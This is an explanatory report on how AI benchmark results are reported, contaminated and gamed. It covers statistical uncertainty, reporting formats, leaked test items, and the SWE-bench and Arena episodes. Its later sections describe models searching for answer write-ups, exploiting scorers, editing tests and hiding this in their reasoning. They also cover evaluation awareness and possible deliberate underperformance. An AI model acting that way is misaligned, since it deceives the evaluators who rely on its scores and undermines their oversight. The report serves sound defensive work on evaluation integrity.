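Question numbers have to refer to the same questions in both sets of results. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, and compared the results with the official ones question by question. They couldn't do this for one benchmark because the order of the rows in the underlying data had changed, so the same instructions selected different examples.

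### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

In February 2026 the American agency NIST published a statistical guide, NIST AI 800-3. The announcement, NIST's *New Report*, explains that a score might estimate either how well a model does on the exact questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) or how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions (generalised accuracy).

Two models could both score 83% on a 100-question benchmark. The first always gives the same answers, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain because it could score higher or lower on another 100 questions, and rerunning the original ones would not reduce that uncertainty. The second model has an 83% chance of getting each question right. After one run, its benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy both have a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, which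 ten runs would reduce to 1.2.

Real models fall somewhere in between. NIST found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one on reading simple tables and the other on formal logic. The models were more consistent when repeating a question about tables than one about logic, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. A tester with money to spare should therefore favour adding more questions for the tables and more runs for the logic.

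The usual calculation treats every question as a random draw, which gives an interval that is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. So two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider class of questions. For example, a developer could truthfully say that its model beat a rival on the 100 science questions, even if the evidence that it is better at science is weak. A report should therefore specify which kind of accuracy its interval describes.

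NIST also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. When NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy, but it requires extra assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also help identify faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the estimates had little relation to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

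None of these intervals accounts for a wrong answer key or leaked questions. Generalised accuracy also treats the questions as a random sample from a wider class, but the university group's 100 questions were not drawn at random from all of graduate science. An interval of 74% to 89% is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

### A common format for results

Even a complete report is hard to compare with others if every team lays out its results differently. The EvalEval Coalition, a community of more than 500 people working on evaluation, runs two projects to deal with this.

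Every Eval Ever is a file format and a public database. Each record is a structured text file with up to five parts:

- the source, including whether the developer or someone else ran the test
- the model, and the service or software through which the tester ran it
- the settings, such as temperature
- the scores, with their uncertainty and whether a higher number is better
- optionally, the individual questions, answers and marks.

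Software converts logs from Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness into the records, so users of these frameworks don't have to fill them in by hand. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, which had arrived in 31 formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the results could cost up to $370,000.

The format prevents some simple misunderstandings. Researchers often check whether compressing a model has damaged it by measuring perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. For Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from the same predictions. Someone who saw both numbers labelled only "perplexity" might conclude that the model had become much worse.

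The database accepts incomplete records and keeps conflicting ones, so it can hold both of LLaMA's MMLU scores. Requiring every field would have excluded most existing results, but the database can't supply information that nobody recorded. In the HELM comparison, the official records for one set of models contained blank answers, which had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and low but positive scores. The individual answers showed the fault, although records like these can't always reveal the cause.

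### What the Evaluation Cards audit found

The coalition's second project combines these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models and shows readers what is missing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used it to audit about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

In the audit, 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test. Each entry was one model's result on one benchmark by one measure. For ordinary tests, the only required fields were the temperature and the limit on output length. For agent tests, the framework, the plan and the limits on the run were also required. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of entries.

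The results in that 96.5% may still be correct, and some may be reproducible. Much of the data came from leaderboards, and a developer may have published the temperature in a paper that the database didn't capture. A few large sources can also dominate a count of this kind. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of rows in Every Eval Ever didn't identify the service that ran the model, but the figure was 73% when they gave each of the 31 formats equal weight. However, the audit set a low bar. A result could pass without the random seed or hardware details, and still be impossible to repeat exactly.

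The comparison between developers and outside testers is more informative, because it covers the same 180 pairs of models and benchmarks. Outside testers supplied only 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and developers supplied none, even though they had the easiest access to the information.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Some of these pairs may have a second result in a paper that the project hasn't collected. The single reporter usually isn't the model's developer. Results that came only from developers made up 15.1% of the total for agent benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Still, if a lone tester made a mistake like Singapore's initial 89.9% in the pilot, the database would have no second score to reveal it.

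The audit found 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. The paper also reports that only 7.2% of all model and benchmark pairs with more than one reporter showed such a gap. Those pairs probably include many for which the organisations had reported different measures, so their scores could not be compared.

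The 51.9% figure doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable. The 181 groups are a tiny part of the database, and they aren't a random sample because organisations chose which models and benchmarks to test. Gaps can also exceed the threshold by chance. If two laboratories gave a model the same 100 questions under identical conditions, and it had an 83% chance of getting each one right, their scores would differ by more than five points about 30% of the time. Chance would produce fewer such gaps on larger benchmarks, and differences in method, like those in the joint exercises, could account for many of the gaps that chance doesn't explain.

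The audit shows that readers can rarely tell from the collected records why two scores differ. If neither record includes the temperature or the length limit, readers can't rule out even the simplest explanations.

### Registering the plan in advance

Even a detailed report can mislead if the team chose what to report after seeing the results. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 unrelated benchmarks, using the 5% significance level. There is a 64% chance that at least one benchmark will show a significant difference. If the developer publishes only the benchmark on which its model came out ahead, readers will get the wrong impression, even though the reported confidence interval may be correct.

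Preregistration means writing down the aims and methods before collecting the data. NAAIMES considers it best practice, and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the team sets up the model. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for doing it. A team sets its goals, designs the evaluation and registers a plan before running anything. The team can change the plan later but must document and justify the changes. In the example above, readers would see that the developer had planned 20 comparisons and could ask about the other 19.

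Carro and colleagues point out that the largest AI developers reveal very little in recent reports about why they chose their benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. The evidence that preregistration helps comes mainly from fields such as medicine and psychology, where it tends to reduce false positives. Preregistration is still rare in AI. Ghosh and colleagues audited 635 benchmarks and found no link to a preregistered plan for any of them, although their automated sources may have missed some.

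Elicitation is largely trial and error, so prompts are hard to register in advance. A team can still register how long it will spend on tuning, which questions it will keep for the final run, and when it will stop. Urgent work can be registered too, because an institute can approve a standard plan months before it knows which model it will test. The time available after a release can be short, and UK AISI and US CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release.

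### How rigid a report template should be

In February 2026, the International Network listed how flexible report templates should be as one of its open questions, and the sources still disagree. ISED expects templates to become more common and points to one from US CAISI. It accepts that more uniform templates make results easier to compare, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. For example, if a form had no box for rejected prompts, a team could fill in every required box and still leave out the 19 prompts it had rejected.

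Ghosh and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards without compulsory fields, grades or pass marks, because earlier forms that evaluators had to complete by hand never became widespread. Carro and colleagues worry instead that a factsheet filled in afterwards can "wash" questionable practices and give a false sense of quality. Making the template stricter or looser would not solve that problem, because the team would still fill it in after seeing the results.

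A NIST draft on documenting datasets and models suggests a possible compromise, although it doesn't cover evaluation results. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reports that the draft was open for comment until 16 September 2026. It is voluntary and has few requirements, but anyone who claims to conform to it must meet them.

The same approach could work for evaluation reports. The audit is a strong argument against making every field optional, since most entries lack a temperature even though recording one takes seconds. A template could have a short compulsory core covering the exact model, settings, code version, scoring, number of questions and attempts, uncertainty, and conflicts of interest. Evaluators would have to fill in every box in the core, if only with "not recorded". The other fields would depend on the test, since an agent evaluation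 needs details of tools and budgets that a multiple-choice quiz doesn't.

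## How published tests lose their value through training and tuning

Readers can find out from a full report how a team ran a test, but not what the model had already learned about it. Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, so they usually can't tell whether a score on a public benchmark reflects only the model's ability or also earlier exposure to the questions.

### From release to the next model

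Once the university group's 100 science questions and answer key are public, other researchers copy the file into their own projects, and people discuss the harder questions on forums. Some of this material will reach the next models' training data unless someone filters it out.

A developer that wants a higher score can train a model on the 100 questions or, as ISED warns, on synthetic questions generated from them.

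A test also loses value when it is used to choose between models, even if nobody trains on anything related to it. A company near the end of development usually has several versions of a model. If it releases whichever scores best on the 100 questions, part of that model's lead will be luck. Finally, later models may recognise the test.

These practices leave different traces:

| What the developer did | What tends to show in the data |
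|---|---|
| Collected the test by accident | The model can write out questions and answers that nobody gave it, and it does worse on fresh questions of equal difficulty |
| Trained on the test deliberately | The same signs, often stronger |
| Practised the skill on similar problems | No recitation; scores hold up on fresh questions if the skill is general, and fall if the model learned only this test's format |
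| Published only the best result | No recitation; the score tends to fall when someone repeats the test with new questions or new judges |

No one can tell from a model's output whether it was trained on a test accidentally or deliberately, because the model memorises the same file in the same way. Only the developer's own records can show intent. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained small, outdated models on public test sets. The models reached top rankings on HELM but generalised poorly to other material.

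### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its hand-checked set of 500 programming tasks, and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI looked for faults in the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that was not in the task description, such as the exact function name "get_annotation". Others checked for whole features that the description had left out.

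OpenAI picked these tasks because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks still number 82 of the 500, or 16.4%. If nobody could solve those from the instructions alone, a model with no prior knowledge of them could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

Contamination can give a model details that a faulty task requires but its description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software being tested, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the leading score had risen in the previous six months (6 points). Some of the 31 solutions may have been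 good guesses, but memorisation could plausibly account for a gain of that size.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to draw out details, and a judge model checked that it hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced specific fixes or wording for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, so the audit shows that contamination affected three companies' models but not how many points each gained from it.

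Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the advantage. They disguised the software behind the tasks by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it, and checked that every bug was still there. They also reworded the bug reports. Success rates fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini, mostly because of the new names.

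To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them with or without the disguise. This suggests, though not conclusively, that the disguise did not add difficulty, since a drop in the same proportion as before would have meant only four or five fewer tasks solved. Some of the lost points also reflected useful knowledge, because a model's familiarity with popular software helps its users, just as a programmer who knows Django well is better at fixing it.

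### The replacement

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had found fewer signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. If 30% are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have lenient tests that accept incomplete work. In others, the model must have guessed an unstated requirement or known it already, and the audit doesn't separate these explanations. OpenAI's evidence suggests that SWE-bench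 Pro failed mainly because of poor tasks rather than leaked answers.

Both retirements came after companies had spent months promoting models with these scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including known hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. SWE-bench Verified could have carried such a second score as soon as someone identified its faulty tasks.

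### How leaked questions affect scores

Contamination studies from 2023 and 2024 relied on indirect signs, such as a model completing a test question from its first half. But a model can sometimes guess the rest of a question it has never seen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) set a stricter standard. It examined four public base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. A base model given a list of questions and answers tends to continue the list.

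The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another item from the same test as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to reproduce items from HumanEval, a programming test, in their original order, including a spelling mistake.

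The table shows the share of items that leaked from each of three tests, and each model's average score over 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA (science) | GSM8K (maths) | Average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
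| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but this doesn't show that it is the weakest model. The adjusted average is best read as a minimum, because ERNIE might have answered many of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them. On GSM8K, for example, it scored 91.2% before the adjustment and 17.2% after it. Only about 20% of the questions had not leaked, so it must have answered roughly 86% of those correctly. Most of its maths score may therefore be genuine, unless it had also memorised questions that it didn't write out.

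The strict rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests and revised solutions, yet the rule counted only 6.1% of it as leaked to ERNIE. A low figure is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen a test.

Tuning a model to a test without using its actual questions, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls "benchmaxxing", is harder to detect than training on the questions themselves because the model has no memorised text to reproduce. One way to look for it is to change familiar tasks slightly and see whether scores fall. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, were written from scratch to limit contamination. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, altered the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. The paper tested models on both benchmarks and reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original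 version to 62.5% on the altered one, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with overfitting, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder, and the comparison included no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals.

They also looked for knowledge of the hidden tests in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for this task, its list included all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

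A trained musician could also suggest plausible ranges, and an automated judge produced the counts, so some of the nine may be lucky guesses. The result in an earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the paper set out to replicate, is harder to attribute to luck. They edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

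Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. This means there are no fixed questions to leak, but companies can still choose which results the public sees.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were privately testing many unreleased versions of their models on Arena and could then publish only the best score. Meta was testing 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this.

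The team entered the same model twice to measure the benefit. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that chooses which score to publish can benefit from noise. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the highest of 27 identical models' scores would typically be about 20 points above their average. A company whose versions differ in quality would gain more. How much more is unclear, because Singh and colleagues describe their simulation inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50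 points from 20 in another.

LMArena also replied that any company could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues saw no academic laboratory doing so and suspect that only some providers knew they could.

Arena still allows companies to test models privately and still gives them conversation data from those tests. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model that a company has tested anonymously gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. The new votes remove the advantage of a score that was high by chance, but the company keeps the advantage of having picked the version whose style Arena's voters prefer.

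### Recognising a test

A model can recognise that something is a test without having seen it before. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Of each company's models, the newest did best.

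If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a safety evaluation will make it look safer than it is. If it deliberately underperforms on tests it recognises, an evaluation of dangerous abilities will miss them. But Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, adds that different ways of measuring awareness of being tested may capture different things.

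Li and colleagues did not compare published tests with unpublished ones, so it is still unknown how much publication helps models recognise that they are being tested. A model might recognise a famous scenario from its training data, but it could also recognise a secret multiple-choice exam by its format. Keeping a test private therefore protects it much better against memorised answers than against recognition. Test authors can use the EvalDetectBench software, which works with any evaluation written for Inspect, to find out how recognisable their test is before they release it.

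### Partial remedies

The easiest precaution is a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that an author puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. This works only if developers choose to do it and the copies still contain the string. Someone who quotes a question on a forum will probably leave it out, and so will a model that writes similar questions. The bug fixes in SWE-bench were in public software before the benchmark existed, so no marker in the benchmark's files could have kept them out of training data. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary string, as well as password protection for test files, which would at least stop automatic collection.

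Rewriting a test's questions can stop a model from relying on memorised wording, but the rewrite has to change whatever the model remembers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, rewording only the bug reports left two models' scores unchanged and lowered a third's by 2 points. Renaming the code lowered all three scores by between 6 and 7.4 points. New wording can also change a question's difficulty. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing models from the outside, compares accuracy on a public question with accuracy on independently written versions that need the same answer and reasoning. It treats a possible mismatch between versions as a separate source of error, which is sensible because an outside auditor can't rule it out.

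New test items are a stronger defence, since a model can't have trained on something that didn't yet exist, but new material often reuses old material. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 software projects from the last three months of 2023, almost all created after the models' reported training cutoffs. It flagged 68 to 82 projects as probably memorised, depending on the model. Chance alone would flag about 29 at the significance level it used, so the true number is smaller than the raw count, but some memorisation probably did occur.

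Fresh items also make scores hard to compare over time. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks. The newer tasks may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. Fresh items also lose their value once companies train on later data, so someone has to keep paying for new ones.

Automatic generation reduces that cost. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ArxivRollBench, which turns scientific papers from each new six-month period into questions, such as putting fragments of text in the right order. This is cheap to repeat, but ordering fragments is a poor measure of scientific ability. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that writes entirely new problems. Three leading models were much worse at guessing missing parts of these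 problems than of existing benchmarks, which suggests less memorisation. However, the paper suggests that patterns in some problems may still have helped the models guess. If the generator is public, developers can also use it to produce unlimited practice problems in the same style as the test.

Developers can also remove suspect items from their own results. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged problems from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. This is more honest than reporting the full score, but screening can miss memorised problems. If each company removes different problems, their scores also stop being comparable.

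*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a held-out set addresses only one of them. The categories need more work, since two outside coders who applied them often disagreed. Even so, test authors would be wise to combine several remedies.

### When training toward a test improves the ability

Training toward a published test can be worthwhile. Arena's operators argued this in a statement quoted by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Teachers set past papers for a similar reason, and students often do learn from them.

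Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test closely modelled on Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. The models became better at giving answers that Arena's visitors like. This is a real gain for a company whose customers want the same thing, but it is of little use to a hospital.

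On MaxxBench, both models scored lower when the tasks changed, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro still solved 68% of the altered tasks and stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Most of what the two models had learned carried over. The experiment can't show how much of that ability came from training aimed at benchmarks, because nobody has tested otherwise identical models trained without it.

Training toward a test is most likely to help if the tasks cover the real work broadly and the scorer accepts only real success. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of new physics problems because the university group's test is popular. If the model then improves just as much on questions from a different university, in a different format, it has become better at physics. By contrast, training toward SWE-bench Verified partly teaches a model to guess function names that no user would ask for. Similarly,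 a model that has learned to refuse 500 published requests is safer only if it also refuses similar unpublished ones.

Even training that really improves a model can make the test less useful for comparing it with others. If two models are equally good at physics but only one has been trained on the test's format, that one will probably score higher. The developer may have been right to do this, but a buyer choosing between the two still needs a test whose format neither has been trained on.

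## Stopping models from finding answers or exploiting the scorer during a test

A model that never saw a test in training can still find the answers while taking it. An agent with command-line and internet access can search for a published solution or look for a weakness in the program that scores its work.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, US CAISI, late 2025) divides cheating by models into two categories. In solution contamination, a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scorer and earns a high mark without doing the intended task. Neither term implies bad intent. US CAISI's *Background* to the study judges cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood this, because the score misleads readers in both cases.

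### How published material helps a model cheat

Solution contamination often comes from material that people published for good reasons. Cybench takes its hacking tasks from past competitions, and competitors often post write-ups of their solutions. US CAISI searched its logs and found that GPT-5 and o3 had fetched such write-ups to solve some tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 sometimes looked at newer versions of the software used in the tasks, which contain the answers.

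A model can also find answers without an internet connection. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that the saved history of a project's code, supplied with the task, could reveal later changes to that code. US CAISI had left a Cybench solution string in a configuration file that agents could open. New test items protect against contamination through training, but not against a model finding the solution online or on the test machine during the test.

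Public scoring code lets other testers check the marking, but it also shows a model how to pass. BenchJack used such code to build its exploits. Models can also find loopholes when the scoring code is not public. When US CAISI ran its own non-public version of CVE-Bench, several models caused the effect that the scorer checks for, such as a crash, without using the specified flaw, for example by overloading the server.

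The effect of looking up answers varies widely. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six public sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set of exam questions, the agent found pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter. But the researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by no more than 4% on any of the six sets. The agent would probably have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway, since it scored 72% on MedMCQA with web search turned off.

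*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. In 331 of 494 successful runs (67%), the agent took a shortcut, usually by finding the paper behind the problem and copying its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.85 out of 1, and the rest averaged 0.40. Copying probably helps most on problems the agent couldn't have solved alone.

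The 67% rate was the highest among the 15 benchmarks in the audit, and five had no cases. For another five, Shao and colleagues looked only at runs that already seemed suspicious, so those rates don't measure how common shortcuts are.

### Attempts and successes

Hamin and Edelman counted the logs in which a model succeeded by cheating. Solution contamination led to success in 0.3% of logs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Grader gaming led to success in 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on the internal CVE-Bench. A person confirmed every case, but the automated search may have missed others, so all four figures are lower bounds.

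These percentages are also shares of all attempts, including failed ones. If the models had solved a fifth of the CVE-Bench tasks, for example, the 4.8% would be about a quarter of their successes. The averages hide differences between models. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which made 498 attempts. Grader gaming therefore raised its score by about one percentage point and had no detected effect on the other four models' scores.

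Attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and some did so on most attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests that would mark their work, but the edits had no effect because the scorer restores the original tests before marking.

UK AISI measured how often models tried to cheat in its own hacking tests in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, which ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These rates are lower bounds because they include only the attempts that an automated monitor detected.

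UK AISI reads transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes and knows of no successful cheating in those results. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out cheating that went unnoticed.

The British rates don't show that cheating has increased since the American study, because the two institutes tested different models on different tasks, and UK AISI counted any action outside a task's scope, even if it couldn't have raised the score. Only successful cheating distorts a score, but testers can use the frequency of attempts to judge how much checking they will have to do.

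Asking a model about its own cheating is not a reliable check. In UK AISI's experiments, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often gave no sign of the cheating either. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87%.

### Three estimates for one model

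Testers who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to apply its time-horizon measure, which is based on how long tasks take humans, to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs with cheating.

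| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting the runs as failures is too harsh if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for ability it did not show. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

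METR's standard method counts them as failures, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Two institutes could therefore start with the same transcripts and publish results that differ by a factor of more than 20. A report on an agent test should state how many runs involved cheating, how the testers scored those runs, and what the result would have been under the other scoring methods.

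### Internet access and rules in the prompt

Blocking internet access is the most direct way to stop models from looking up answers. US CAISI reports that when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, models' scores fell by about 15%.

US CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed. The benchmark's documentation did not state a clear preference, so US CAISI learned only from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they were running it without access, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The difference probably had little effect on US CAISI's scores, since it found only two successful lookups in about 2,500 attempts. The effect could be larger with newer models that search better.

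US CAISI decided to run its programming tests fully offline. In its hacking tests, agents can install software packages and visit approved websites. These limits make a test less realistic, because human attackers read documentation online, and US CAISI had seen agents do the same for legitimate reasons. A hacking test with no internet access may understate the danger from a model, but full access may overstate it by letting the model copy a solution.

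Clear rules in the prompt take little effort to add, but they need careful wording. US CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench limited models to the materials provided, which ruled out downloading the target program's source code, something a human researcher would often do. The new prompt allows this but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. It also includes a warning that causing the required effect by another route will count as a failure.

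If a rule is ambiguous, the score depends partly on how each model interprets it. Models that obey a rule are at a disadvantage if nobody enforces it. Testers can enforce rules by reviewing transcripts afterwards, or by using a second model to mark any run that breaks them as failed. They should also treat a change to the rules as a new version of the test, since METR believes prompt wording can affect how often models cheat.

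### Keeping the answers away from the agent's code

To mark a programming task, the scorer usually has to run the agent's code, which can then interfere with the marking. Adopting Inspect doesn't automatically prevent this. Its scorers run outside the sandbox, but *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scorers typically run the agent's code inside the sandbox where the agent worked, with anything it left there still in place. Testers can reduce the risk by restoring the original tests before marking, or by adding tests the agent has never seen.

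Houlamy and colleagues built a stronger defence called SplitBench. When an agent finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a clean environment. A separate, trusted program holds the correct answers. It sends test inputs into that environment and compares the outputs with the answers.

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts numbers. The clean environment receives an unsorted list but never the sorted one. Even if the agent's code took over the whole environment, it could pass only by returning the numbers in the right order. The scoring code can therefore be public. Only the answers and a random number that the tester chooses for each run have to stay secret.

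The researchers used coding agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE to this system. The median cost was about $10 per task, so cost is a weak reason to leave a popular programming benchmark unprotected. SplitBench agreed with the original scorers on 98.7% of attempts.

The researchers then had agents attack the converted tasks with full access to the scoring code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the rest succeeded because the original tasks had weak tests, which a secure scorer can't fix. SplitBench protects the answers only while a test is running, so an agent with internet access may still find answers that the benchmark's developers have posted online.

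### Reviewing transcripts for cheating

Transcript review can catch cheating that other defences miss, but long agent runs produce too much text for people to read in full. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' reviews of transcripts with those of human reviewers on several widely used benchmarks. Of the cases where the human reviewers judged that an agent had improper access to an answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and GPT-5.4 caught 70%.

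GPT-5.4 also flagged 16% of the transcripts that reviewers considered clean. If 50 of 1,000 transcripts contained this problem, GPT-5.4 would find 35 of them and raise about 150 false alarms, so roughly four in five of its flags would be wrong. Mohl and colleagues recommend that people check the flags.

When reviewers miss cases of cheating, a team also has to review more transcripts. A perfect reviewer who finds no cheating in 60 random transcripts can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. Mohl and colleagues estimate that the same confidence requires about 75 transcripts if people catch 80% of cases, and about 120 if a model catches half. By the same reasoning, a model that catches half would have to review about 2,000 transcripts to rule out a rate of 0.3%, the rate US CAISI detected on Cybench.

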